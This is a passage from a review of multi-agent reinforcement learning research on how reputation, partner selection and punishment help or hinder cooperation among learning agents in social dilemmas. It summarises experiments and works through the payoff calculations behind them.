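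The Q-learners mostly defected. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5, they did hardly any better than under a norm that labelled everyone bad, and even at a ratio of 10 they reached only about 40% cooperation. When everyone defects regardless of labels, an agent gains nothing by keeping a good label, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium, as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

The researchers tried two ways of moving agents to the better equilibrium. One was to add fixed reciprocators, which always cooperated with good agents and defected against bad ones. The other was an introspective reward, which replaced the agent's payoff U with:

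R = αU + (1 − α)S

S is what the agent would earn by playing against itself. The main results at a ratio of 5 were:

| Who assigned the labels | Fixed reciprocators | Introspection | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central authority | 20% | None | Reliable |
| Central authority | None | α = 0.6 | Up to 75% |
| Central authority | 5% | α = 0.6 | At least 90% |
| The agents | 50% | None | 30% |
| The agents | 50% | α = 0.6 | 80% |

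The shift at 20% roughly fits a simple calculation. With two reciprocators in a group of ten, two of every nine of a learner's encounters are with a reciprocator, so a good label adds about 0.99 × 5 × 2/9 = 1.1 points in the next round, slightly more than the 1 point it gives up by cooperating. With one reciprocator, a good label would add only 0.55. Adding reciprocators therefore gives a learner a reason to care about its label before any other learner does.

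Introspection works differently because it shapes the reward. An agent that would cooperate with itself has S = 4, and one that would defect has S = 0. At α = 0.6, switching to cooperation adds 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points of introspective reward and lowers the game reward by 0.6 points. This encourages cooperation whether or not any agent uses the labels, but it does not lead agents to trust the same label. Some learned to cooperate with "good" partners and others with "bad" ones, which kept cooperation at 75% or below.

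When the agents also had to assign the labels, they needed both remedies. With both, they settled on image scoring in three quarters of cases, although that rule makes no exception for justified punishment.

### Larger populations and different learners

*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) concluded from such evidence that reputation alone is not a strong factor in the emergence of cooperation among learners. Later results suggest this conclusion was too general. In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) trained 500 Q-learners with random matching and no added reward. They learned to cooperate under the stern judging and simple standing norms, but defected under image scoring, shunning and a norm that labelled everyone bad.

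Both successful norms had a tipping point. Unconditional defectors competed for a while with agents that discriminated by reputation, and once enough agents discriminated, the whole population moved quickly to cooperation. Stern judging needed fewer discriminators than simple standing to reach it.

Chiva Gil attributes the better results to what the agents observed and how they updated their estimates. His agents saw their own reputation as well as their partner's, which matters because Q-learning connects an action to later rewards through the next state. If the state contains only the partner's reputation, the agent's move doesn't affect the next state, and defecting always appears better by c. Anastassacos and colleagues describe the states in their reputation experiment as the opponents' reputations but classify the learned strategies by both players' reputations, so it is unclear how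 much of the difference in results comes from what the agents observed.

Cooperation was more likely when agents' updates varied more at random, or when agents made larger adjustments to the estimates they used more often. Geng and colleagues found a similar effect of randomness in a one-round Stag Hunt, where learners escaped mutual defection sooner if they updated from smaller batches of experience. Chiva Gil's results are preliminary and don't measure how much each design choice contributed, but they show that the failure in 2021 was not inherent in Q-learning with reputations.

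In large populations, it also matters who benefits from cooperation. Smit and Santos divided their agents into a majority and a minority, with norms under which dealings within a group could be judged differently from dealings between groups. If the majority defected, the minority could not sustain cooperation even among its own members, but the majority could still cooperate if the minority defected. Q-learners reached fair cooperation under fewer norms than evolutionary theory predicted. When the benefits of cooperation were low, they reached it only if some agents were cooperative from the start.

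### One observer per game

All these reputation systems made every agent's label public. Leung, Turrini and colleagues returned to partner selection in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (2026) and asked how little agents need to know. They used 30 Q-learners, the same payoffs as in the 2019 experiment, and no norm. Each agent remembered only the last move it had seen each other agent make.

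When agents had data only on how others had treated them, fewer than 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation, partly because only the agent that chose a partner learned from the choice. When both players updated their assessments of each other as partners, mutual cooperation rose above 40%.

The Observer Model kept this change and added one randomly chosen observer to each game. Mutual cooperation then rose above 90% after about 17,000 episodes. Only two of the other 29 agents, the partner and the observer, saw each move. But every agent picked a partner in every round, so an agent played two games a round on average and watched one more. Watching the extra game doubled the number of moves it saw.

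The extra information also changed whom agents chose. With only their own experience, agents picked an average of 1.5 different partners per episode and were left with a bad partner if that partner changed its behaviour. With observers, they picked an average of 4.26. They also chose tit-for-tat players much more often, which helped those players survive and keep punishing defectors. In groups of 50, mutual cooperation fell to about 85%, but adding a second observer brought it back above 90%. Faster learning or more exploration produced more unconditional cooperators, and mutual cooperation stayed below 80%.

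The three experiments differ in so many ways that no single factor can explain their results:

| | Anastassacos and colleagues (2021) | Chiva Gil | Leung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10 | 500 | 30 |
| Matching | Random | Random | Agents choose |
| Information | Public labels | Public labels, including one's own | Last move seen |
| Norm | Stern judging | Several, of which two worked | None |
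| Algorithm | Q-learning with a table | Several variants of Q-learning | Neural network for partners, table for moves |
| Result | Mostly defection | Cooperation | Over 90% mutual cooperation |

The Observer Model succeeded despite a less favourable benefit-to-cost ratio than the 5 at which the learners failed in 2021. Its payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 are equivalent to a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, with 1 point added to every outcome. There are two plausible reasons why partner selection worked without a norm. First, the added point makes even a game of mutual defection worth playing, which gives agents a reason to attract partners. Second, agents responded directly to moves, so they had no labels to interpret.

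### Choosing neighbours on a network

*Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren and Zeng, 2024) studied 900 agents on a grid, where each could interact only with its four neighbours. In every round, an agent chose which neighbours to play with and a single action, cooperate or defect, to use with all of them. Two neighbours played only if both agreed. Two cooperators received 1 each, an agent that defected against a cooperator received b, and all other rewards were 0.

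At b = 1.20, 98.7% of the agents ended up cooperating. They had learned to prefer cooperative neighbours, and clusters of cooperators grew as defectors on the edges ran out of partners and changed their behaviour. But a small increase in b, to 1.26, cut cooperation to 29.4%. Memory also helped sustain cooperation. When b rose from 1.20 to 1.22, agents that remembered four rounds kept cooperating, while cooperation among agents that used only the current round fell from 64% to 19%.

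However, this experiment also changed the rewards. Ren and Zeng trained the agents on a utility that compares an agent's payoff with the population's average payoff for the opposite move, and gives more weight to whichever move its neighbours favour. Suppose an agent has four cooperating neighbours, all of them play, and cooperators average 4 points. Ignoring earlier rounds, cooperating has a utility of 4. Defecting at b = 1.20 earns 4.8 points, but its utility is (4.8 − 4 × 4)/5, or about −2.2. The formula makes defection unattractive in a cooperative neighbourhood even before anyone cuts a link. Agents that learned only whether to cooperate did worse than agents that also chose their neighbours, so selection helped, but the experiment cannot show that it would be enough without the changed rewards.

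A designer can also help by keeping groups small. Geng and colleagues studied a public goods game in which a group's contributions grow by a factor r_A in good conditions and r_B in bad ones. Defectors make bad conditions more likely, and only full cooperation restores good ones. Steady cooperation is stable for groups of size k when:

k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

This holds as long as γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1. With factors of 3 and 1.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the limit on group size is 4.35, so groups of four can sustain cooperation but not groups of five.

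### Planners that change connections

A designer can have a planner manage the links between agents instead of leaving them to the agents. This approach builds on experiments with people. Ren and Zeng cite a 2011 study by Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, in which people cooperated more when they could change their connections, because they linked to cooperators and avoided defectors. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) describes two later studies. In 2020 Shirado and Christakis used autonomous agents to rearrange links in human groups and increase cooperation, and in 2023 McKee and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning to recommend changes to people's connections. These experiments are encouraging, but people have social habits that a new Q-learner lacks.

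Oin and colleagues' own planner leaves the network fixed and decides how to divide the resources each neighbourhood produces. The 50 individuals in their simulation copy better-off neighbours instead of learning from their own rewards, so the study is only indirect evidence about learning agents. But it clearly shows what can happen to individuals that a system excludes.

When every member of a neighbourhood received an equal share, cooperation fell almost to zero. When shares were proportional to contributions, cooperation levelled off at about 50%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. Defectors contributed nothing and so received nothing, but individuals needed a minimum stock of resources to cooperate. With four neighbours, the minimum is 5 units, and a defector that starts with 20 units and receives nothing falls below it after four steps. It can then no longer cooperate, even if all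 its neighbours do.

On networks with a few highly connected members, the trained planner raised cooperation to nearly 100% and reduced the Gini coefficient to about 0.3, partly by protecting poorly connected individuals from this trap. But training failed in all eight runs when the planner had no simpler allocation rules to imitate at first, and succeeded in seven when it had a full set of them.

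### Can rejected agents learn to cooperate?

Exclusion creates a similar problem for learners, because an agent that nobody will play with cannot discover that cooperating is worthwhile. The partner-selection experiments avoided this by having every agent choose a partner in every round and not allowing that partner to refuse, so even the least popular defector kept playing and learning. A right to refuse would protect cooperators better, but it could also leave defectors with no chance to learn to cooperate.

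Exclusion may also be unable to start cooperation on its own. *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes two learners that could cut or restore their link as well as cooperate or defect. Cutting links to defectors made cooperation more common but was not enough to start it. The agents first learned some cooperation, then learned to avoid defectors, which reinforced the cooperation. Similarly, agents in the 2019 experiment could choose cooperative partners only after exploration had produced some.

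### Can agents game their record?

If agents judge one another only by the last move, one act of cooperation clears a bad record, so an agent could alternate between defecting and cooperating. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, it would earn 4 when it defects with a clean record. When it then cooperates with a bad record, it would earn 3 from an unconditional cooperator and 0 from a tit-for-tat player. If a share t of its partners play tit-for-tat, it averages (7 − 3t)/2, which is more than the 3 points from steady cooperation only if t is below one third. An agent that could recognise unconditional cooperators could cooperate only with them and average 3.5, however many others played tit-for-tat. The agents in both partner-selection experiments could not learn to alternate in this way, because they did not see their own record when they chose a move.

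More capable learners do manage their reputations. *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced COOPER, a method in which agents learn from game rewards alone both how to judge others and how to act on those judgements. The agents share their opinions with neighbours and estimate their own standing. When the researchers placed one COOPER agent among nine agents with fixed strategies, it cooperated reliably with those whose strategies depended on its reputation and slightly less with unconditional cooperators. It still had a motive to exploit the unconditional cooperators, but it held back from doing so fully because the other agents would have learned of it.

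In groups of ten, COOPER agents cooperated much more than ordinary learners, which ended up defecting. Cooperation never emerged if the agents relied on gossip without judging their own games, and it fell considerably if they did not gossip. In fully connected groups, however, they tended to defect against partners they had recently cooperated with and to cooperate with those they had defected against. A high cooperation rate therefore does not prove that agents have learned to reward good behaviour.

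### What if reputations are false?

Most of these systems depend on honest reports. The central authority in the reputation experiments had no stake in the outcome, and the observers in Leung and colleagues' model recorded moves accurately. Chiva Gil plans to study gossip that may be noisy or dishonest, but his published results rely on a central judge.

Agents with their own interests may have reasons to mislead. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to choose both how much it gave others and what it reported about them. An action or report affects the agent's reward only after it has changed someone's reputation and a later partner has responded. Standard learning methods failed to trace these delayed effects and produced agents that treated everyone alike. The new method builds a model of the other agents from their public behaviour and uses it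 to calculate how each action and report eventually affects the agent's own reward. It achieved 99% of the reward available under full cooperation.

The other agents in this test had fixed strategies based on stern judging or simple standing, so the result shows that a learner can adapt to a working reputation system, but not that a group of such learners would create one. The agent also chose its reports purely for their effect on its own reward, so the method does not require them to be true, even though they were useful in this population.

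## Does the option to punish produce cooperation?

Agents can make defection less rewarding by punishing it, instead of choosing better partners. Giving them a punishing action is a form of environment redesign. In direct punishment, an agent punishes its own partner. In third-party punishment, it punishes another agent for how that agent treated someone else. Punishment is just if the target defected and unjust if the target cooperated.

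With Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a reliable fine of more than 2 points for defecting makes cooperation the better choice, but some agent has to impose it. Suppose that agent loses 1 point each time it punishes. The loss is immediate, and the agent gains only if the defector later cooperates with it. In a group of five with random matching, the defector's next partner is the punisher only one time in four, so the other agents get most of the benefit.

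Each agent would therefore prefer to leave the punishing to others, which is called second-order free riding. If every agent does this, nobody punishes defectors, and defecting again earns more reward than cooperating. Learners also face the same delay as agents that reward one another, because punishing benefits the punisher only after the target has learned from it.

### Punishing at a loss and at a profit

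In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (final version 2025), Nayana Dasgupta and Mirco Musolesi tested whether reputation and partner selection could solve second-order free riding. They trained populations of five agents for 2,000 episodes. At the start of each episode, every agent got a partner for ten rounds, either at random or by choosing one based on public reputations. The chosen agent could not refuse.

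After each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents decided whether to punish. In one design, the two players could punish each other (direct punishment). In another, two randomly chosen outsiders could each punish one of the players (third-party punishment). A third design allowed both kinds. The researchers ran each design with and without partner selection and repeated each of the six combinations twenty times. Every agent had separate deep Q-networks for playing and punishing, and a third for choosing partners in the runs with partner selection.

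Agents were free to punish cooperators or to punish nobody, so both unjust punishment and second-order free riding could develop. The researchers compared two reward schemes:

| | Punisher's reward, costly scheme | Punisher's reward, paid scheme | Target's reward | Punisher's reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Punishing a defector** | −3 | +2 | −3 | +2 |
| **Punishing a cooperator** | −10 | −10 | −3 | −3 |

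Cooperating also raised an agent's reputation by 1, and defecting lowered it by 1. Under the costly scheme, an agent therefore had a reason to punish defectors only if a better reputation later brought it enough benefit, such as better partners.

With the costly scheme, agents in all six combinations learned not to punish and the populations ended in defection, even with reputations and partner selection. With the paid scheme, all six reached cooperation, although about 10% of agents remained defectors under direct punishment with partner selection. Populations of 5 to 30 agents behaved similarly in the tests that included partner selection.

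The new action therefore worked only when the designers rewarded agents for using it on defectors, so this approach combines environment redesign with reward shaping. Dasgupta and Musolesi say that the added reward could stand for something intrinsic or extrinsic, such as the right to take an offender's property. Either way, something has to identify the defectors before it can reward the agents who punish them. An authority that can identify defectors could also fine them directly, without waiting for other agents to learn to punish them.

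The researchers tested only a loss of 3 and a gain of 2, so the experiment does not show that just punishment must always be profitable. A better reputation might have outweighed a loss of half a point, for example.

### More cooperation, less reward

Early in training, the agents had not yet learned whom to punish. Under the scheme that rewarded punishment, an agent gained 2 for punishing a defector and lost 10 for punishing a cooperator, so one that punished indiscriminately would break even only if five out of six targets were defectors. Punishment is therefore easiest to learn where defection is common.

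This fits what happened under direct punishment. For roughly the first 140 episodes, agents punished cooperators so often that they discouraged one another from learning to cooperate. They then learned that punishing defectors increased their reward, and by about episode 265 they punished almost only defectors. Cooperation rose quickly from about episode 350. As defectors became rarer, agents gained less from punishing, so they punished less and a few defectors remained.

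With third-party punishment, agents punished mainly defectors from early on, and cooperation rose sooner and further. But these agents never completely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest cooperation rose so fast that the agents saw too few defectors to learn the difference properly.

Populations with both kinds of punishment cooperated the most and reached cooperation the fastest, yet they had the lowest total reward. Their games gave agents twice as many opportunities to punish, and every unjust punishment lost the group 13 points. Populations with direct punishment and partner selection cooperated less but had the highest total reward, because their agents eventually punished very little.

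Even justified punishment reduced the group's total by a point under the paid scheme, since the punisher gained 2 and the target lost 3. Without such a payment, both sides lose. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) describes peer punishment as destroying value "twice over" because nobody receives what the two sides give up. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) similarly notes that higher contributions do not necessarily leave a group of people better off once the losses from punishment are subtracted.

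Some of the difference in results between direct and third-party punishment may come from what the agents knew, not from who did the punishing. Agents with third-party punishment saw reputations when they chose whether to cooperate, while agents with only direct punishment did not. The researchers had given each design the information that produced the most cooperation in earlier tests.

Agents cooperated more when they decided whether to punish based only on the latest moves. When they could also see reputations, defection spread under both direct and third-party punishment.

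Under direct punishment without partner selection, cooperation also went through small cycles after about episode 750. When cooperation rose, agents had fewer defectors to punish for profit, so they punished less. Defection then became more attractive and increased until punishment rose again. Partner selection removed these cycles, probably because defectors played fewer games even when nobody punished them.

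### Letting the punisher keep the fine

An agent that receives the fines it imposes can recover the reward it loses by punishing. *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021) gave Q-learners the option to impose such fines. In each round, an agent chose its own move and whether to penalise cooperation, defection or neither by its partner. If the partner made the penalised move, the fine passed from the partner to the agent. This transfer left the group's total reward unchanged, unlike punishment in the experiments by Dasgupta and Musolesi.

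In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5, a fine of 2 worked best. Over 100 runs, pairs of agents consistently reached full cooperation after about 500 of the 4,000 rounds. Without penalties, some pairs ended in mutual defection.

But the rules also made it profitable to penalise cooperation. If both agents cooperate and penalise defection, each earns 1 point. An agent that switches to penalising cooperation earns 1 + 2 = 3. Its partner then has a reason to defect, which makes it profitable to penalise defection again. In any equilibrium of a single round, each agent cooperates exactly half the time, because otherwise its partner could profit by always penalising whichever move the agent makes more often.

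Full cooperation was therefore not an equilibrium of this game. Schmid and colleagues also found no stable equilibrium in their analysis, and suggest that learning may have settled on cooperation because exploration fell from 100% of moves to almost none during the experiment. The agents may have kept cooperating only because they had stopped trying alternatives, so the result is weak evidence that cooperation would survive continued learning.

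The researchers then tested a public goods game with groups of 32, 64 and 128 agents. Each agent could penalise one randomly matched partner per round. With penalties, more than 90% of agents cooperated at all three group sizes, while cooperation without penalties was low and unstable.

Unjust punishment persisted here too. In the groups of 64, with a fine of 160, the agents settled into roughly these roles, averaged over 25 runs:

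| Agent's own move | Move it penalised | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Defection | 50 |
| Cooperate | Cooperation | 10 |
| Defect | Cooperation | 4 |

Each of the 50 agents in the top row had a 14 in 63 chance, about 22%, of being matched in any round with a partner that would fine it for cooperating. Agents that penalised cooperation collected a fine in nearly every round, because nearly everyone cooperated. The high cooperation rate and the unchanged total reward do not show this transfer from one group of cooperators to another.

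### Practice at enforcing a rule

Agents in a grid world have to learn how to punish, which involves recognising an offender, getting close to it and aiming. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021), in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, studied how agents acquire this skill. They trained populations of 12 agents, eight of which took part in each episode. Eating a poisonous berry reduced the value of later berries from 4 points to 1 after a delay of 100 steps, which made it hard for agents to work out which berry had harmed them.

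The researchers compared three sets of rules. The first had no taboos, the second made the poisonous berry taboo, and the third added a taboo on a harmless berry, which they called a "silly rule". Eating a taboo berry marked an agent with a change of colour that only the other agents could see. A punished agent lost 35 points. The punisher gained 15 points if the target was marked and lost 20 if it was not.

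Agents first stopped punishing unmarked agents, then got better at punishing marked ones, and only afterwards learned to avoid the taboo berries. Without a taboo, they never learned to avoid the poison. Among the 15 populations where only the poisonous berry was taboo, those that punished more early in training spent much less time poisoned later (correlation −0.79).

The silly rule helped agents learn to avoid the poison because it gave them more offenders to practise punishing, and the skill of punishing is the same whichever berry an offender has eaten. However, punishing others and avoiding a harmless berry both reduce the total reward. When the researchers divided training into ten periods and corrected for multiple comparisons, the silly rule significantly raised the total reward in only two periods, both in the first half of training.

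These results may help explain why third-party punishers in the Prisoner's Dilemma never fully learned to spare cooperators: a population that cooperates early gives its punishers little practice. But the berry world was not a social dilemma, because berries were plentiful and the poison harmed only the agent that ate it. The experiment shows how agents can learn to enforce a rule when the designers mark offenders and reward agents for punishing them, but not that such enforcement can overcome a conflict between private and collective interests.

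### When the group decides what is wrong

Agents can also learn from one another what to punish. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) gave all agents a record of who had punished whom and in what situation. Each agent trained a classifier on this record to predict whether the group would punish a behaviour. It then received an intrinsic reward for punishing behaviour that the classifier predicted the group would punish, and a penalty, usually twice as large, for punishing anything else.

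One test world had red, green and blue berries, which grew faster when a single colour dominated. Half the agents preferred red and half preferred green. The second world was a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, in which apples grew only if the agents concentrated on cleaning one kind. In both worlds, agents had to agree on what to do and stop each other from free-riding.

The intrinsic reward increased the average collective return in both worlds, even after subtracting the reward agents lost when punished. The agents punished at least as much as before, so the improvement came from a change in whom they punished. But the rules that emerged depended on accidents early in training. Some groups settled on planting blue berries and punished agents that did otherwise, although no agent preferred blue.

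The rules were also fragile. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped the classifiers from learning after a fixed period in most of the experiments. When they let the classifiers continue learning in the Cleanup world, the collective return rose sharply and then fell. They suggest that agents may have kept punishing at random after most had started cooperating, which trained the classifiers to treat cooperation as wrong, or that the classifiers may have forgotten how to recognise an offence that had become rare. Under either explanation, successful punishment leaves agents with too few examples of offences to keep punishing correctly.

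### Assuming that only defectors get punished

Some studies make unjust punishment impossible. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, placed 10,000 Q-learners on a grid, where each played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. An agent earned 1.1 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −0.1 for cooperating with a defector. Only cooperators could punish, and they could punish only defectors. Agents did not choose whether to punish; the program made each cooperator punish its defecting neighbours with a probability of 20%.

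Even under these favourable assumptions, punishment could reduce cooperation. Without it, about 47% of the agents cooperated. When punishing cost 0.4, fines of up to about 0.62 cut cooperation almost to zero, while slightly larger fines produced high cooperation. Only cooperators bore the cost of punishing, so agents could avoid it by defecting.

A calculation for a single round shows why the outcome depends on how an agent's neighbours behave. An agent gains 0.4 points by defecting against all four neighbours. If all four cooperate, its expected loss from being punished is 0.8 times the fine, so a fine above 0.5 is enough to deter it. If only two cooperate, the expected loss is 0.4 times the fine. If the agent cooperated, it would also lose an expected 0.16 points by punishing its two defecting neighbours, so the fine would have to exceed 1.4 to deter it from defecting.

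Punishment therefore works best where most agents already cooperate. In some conditions, populations with identical settings ended in either widespread cooperation or almost complete defection, depending on whether clusters of cooperators happened to form and grow. When Zhao and colleagues raised the cost of punishing and then lowered it again, the same cost could produce different levels of cooperation on the way up and on the way down.

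*The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) showed that sanctions that redistribute rewards from antisocial roles to prosocial ones can lead selfish learners to take on necessary but poorly rewarded roles. Dasgupta and Musolesi point out, however, that the model makes all agents punish according to a central table, so agents can neither punish unjustly nor leave the punishing to others.

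*Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), a review of models in which strategies spread through a population, describes a public goods game that players can choose not to join. Letting players punish defectors made cooperation more likely, but when they could also punish cooperators, cooperation was about as likely as with no punishment.

### Matching the punishment to the harm

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, criticise the practice of rewarding punishers as unrealistic. In their method, called APC, punishers pay a cost and receive nothing in return. The method has three steps:

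1. Each agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's possible actions would most reduce its own reward. It treats an action as defection if the network gives it a higher probability than a random choice would.
2. The agent punishes more harmful actions more severely. An action with weight w costs the target w times the full fine and the punisher w times the full cost.
3. The agent keeps track of whether punishment is reducing the other's defections. If it isn't, the agent punishes less often.

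In a modified public goods game, the network gave a weight of 1 to contributing nothing, 0.79 and 0.70 to small contributions of 0.1 and 0.2, and 0 to a full contribution. A defector could therefore reduce its punishment by contributing a little more.

The researchers tested APC in four grid worlds with two to twelve agents, with five training runs for each. In one world, any agent could clear a snow pile, in which case it lost 4 points and every agent gained 6. APC agents learned to clear all the piles, while ordinary learners with a simple punishment action waited for others to do it. The ordinary learners also failed in the other three worlds.

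To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers replaced the trained network with a random one, and separately made agents always punish defection, whether or not it was working. The collective rewards were:

| World | APC | Random network | Always punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 24.6 | 0.01 | 24.6 |
| Snow clearing | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag Hunt | 18.96 | 0.01 | 18.96 |
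| Foraging | 439 | 61 | 439 |

Punishing the right actions was essential. Adjusting how often to punish made almost no difference when all agents used APC, because they soon stopped defecting. The adjustment helped against opponents with fixed strategies, because an agent that always punished them kept losing reward without changing their behavior.

These rewards do not subtract the fines or the reward agents lost by imposing them, so they overstate what agents kept when punishment was frequent. The definition of defection is also one-sided, because an agent punishes whatever reduces its own reward, which could include actions that help the rest of the group.

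The tests also showed that rewarding agents for punishing can lead them to neglect the game. In Coin, both agents with an intrinsic reward for following the group's norms ended up punishing every action, and neither learned to collect coins. Agents using Schmid and colleagues' penalty method also neglected the game and did worse than ordinary learners in the other three worlds.

### Why would an agent punish?

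In the experiments where punishment produced cooperation, agents either received something for punishing or could not choose whether to do it:

| Study | Can agents punish cooperators? | What decides whether they punish? | What does punishing a defector bring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Musolesi | Yes | Learning | 2 points in the successful scheme |
| Schmid and colleagues | Yes | Learning | The whole fine |
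| Köster and colleagues | Yes | Learning | 15 points, for marked agents |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Yes | Learning | An intrinsic reward |
| Zhao and colleagues | No | A fixed probability | A cost |
| Tang and colleagues | If their network treats the action as defection | A fixed formula | A cost |

Research on Cleanup fits the same pattern. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that agents in the game learn to punish free riders when designers combine the fining beam with another mechanism, such as inequity aversion or reputation.

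APC avoids payments by using the formula to determine when an agent punishes and how severely, while the agent's learned policy controls its other actions. The proof that APC agents learn to cooperate in a public goods game relies on this. An agent's expected loss from punishing others is the same whether or not it contributes, so that loss cancels out when the proof compares the two choices.

In that game, five agents can each contribute 1 point to a pot that is tripled and then shared equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 points of its own contribution, so it loses 0.4. With the fine of 0.7 that Tang and colleagues used, one punisher is enough to make contributing worthwhile for the other four agents. A second punisher is needed only to deter the first from defecting. If agents could choose whether to punish, three of the five could therefore stop without making defection profitable for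 anyone.

Each agent would prefer to be one of those three. Whenever an agent tried defecting, each punisher would lose 0.7 points and the others would lose nothing. Selfish learners that could choose would therefore have a reason to stop punishing, and once only one punisher was left, that agent could defect without being fined. If the agents had different owners, APC would need a way to ensure that every owner left the punishment formula switched on.

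## When does retaliation support cooperation, and when does it replace it?

Designers give agents a punishing action so that they will use it on defectors, but learning agents may find other uses for it. One worry is that such interventions increase retaliation without producing stable cooperation. This is hard to test because studies often measure three different behaviours in similar ways:

| Behaviour | What prompts it | What it brings the agent at once |
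|---|---|---|
| Answering defection with defection | The partner defected earlier | The usual payoff for defecting |
| Paying to harm a defector | The target defected earlier | A loss |
| Attacking a rival | The rival competes for a resource | A better chance of taking the resource |

Retaliation is a response to earlier harm or defection, unlike an attack on a rival that has done nothing wrong. An agent can use the same tagging beam for both, so a researcher cannot tell them apart by counting shots and has to know what the target did before each one. Leibo and colleagues classed agents that fired often as defectors, while Hughes and colleagues credited the beam with protecting the apples in Harvest.

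### Fighting over apples

Leibo and colleagues studied attacks in Gathering, a game in which two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Each apple grows back after a fixed delay. Agents can also fire a beam at each other, and an agent hit twice is removed from the game for a fixed time. Neither agent gains or loses points from the hit itself, so the only reason to fire is to collect the apples alone while the other agent is gone.

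The researchers varied both delays, trained the agents for 40 million steps, and measured how often they fired while both agents were in the game. Agents fired more when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the target for longer. This makes sense because aiming takes time, and a rival reduces an agent's harvest only slightly when apples are plentiful. When apples are scarce, removing the rival can nearly double what an agent collects. Some shots may have been retaliation for earlier ones, but the firing rate does not show how many.

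The same kind of conflict explains why the apples recovered in Perolat and colleagues' version of Harvest. The agents had quickly learned not to tag one another, because tagging gained them nothing while apples were plentiful. Once the patches were empty, they learned that tagging a rival left them more of the remaining apples, and they then began to tag even when apples were less scarce. Each hit removed an agent for 25 steps, so 120 hits in a 1,000-step episode would keep an average of three agents out of the game.

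In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could tag. It kept the others out of one part of the map, harvested sustainably there, and collected more than they did. An agent trained alone in Harvest also learned to pick sustainably, since it suffered all the consequences of overpicking. The tagging agent put itself in a similar position by making part of the commons private. Across four maps, rewards were more unequal where the layout let agents shut one another out. Conflict replaced cooperation in these experiments, since the apples survived because some agents could not reach them.

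### When people punish the punishers

Punishing a defector can also provoke retaliation against the punisher. *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) describes an experiment that measured this in groups of four students over ten rounds. In each round, every student received 20 units and chose how many to put into a shared project. Each unit contributed paid each of the four members 0.4 units, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group gained 0.6.

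The students then saw one another's contributions and could pay to reduce one another's income. In a final stage, those who had lost income in this way could pay to strike back at whoever had punished them. In groups that stayed together, the average contributions were:

| Rules | Average contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|
| No punishment | 3.5 |
| Punishment and counter-punishment | 8.4 |
| Punishment only, in a separate session | 14.8 |

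Punishment still raised contributions when students could retaliate, but the effect did not last. Contributions fell from about 12 units at the start to about 3 in the final round. In six of the ten rounds, the groups earned less than they had without punishment.

The students retaliated after only 30% of the 91 punishments, so the threat of retaliation probably did more damage than retaliation itself. They punished less often than people in an earlier experiment without counter-punishment, although they had more free riders to punish. Only 30% of those punished then contributed more, compared with 89% in the earlier experiment. The published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), also reports that cooperators became less willing to punish and that cooperation broke down. Counting retaliatory acts can therefore understate the effect of retaliation,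 because people who fear it stop punishing.

People may take revenge even when they do not know who punished them. Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. A student could pay one token to take three from another member of the group, and nobody learned who had punished them. Students who lost tokens this way in one round spent more in the next on punishing people who had contributed at least as much as they themselves had. This pattern is consistent with revenge, since high contributors are the most likely to punish free riders.

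Average contributions ranged from 29% to 90% of the tokens across cities. They were lower in cities where students punished cooperators more, and punishment there also did less to make low contributors give more. The cities differed in many other ways, so these correlations do not prove that revenge caused the low contributions.

Counter-punishment does not always lower cooperation. Andrighetto et al. did not find this effect when they compared their experiments with earlier ones. Participants who could communicate contributed and earned more than those who could not, whether or not counter-punishment was possible.

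These results may not carry over to learning agents. Anger and ideas of fairness influence people in laboratory experiments, while an independent learner comes to retaliate only if doing so raises its reward.

### What one mistake costs

Retaliation can also go on long after its cause has gone. Suppose two tit-for-tat players, A and B, have been cooperating with Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Then A defects by mistake:

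| Round | A | B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |

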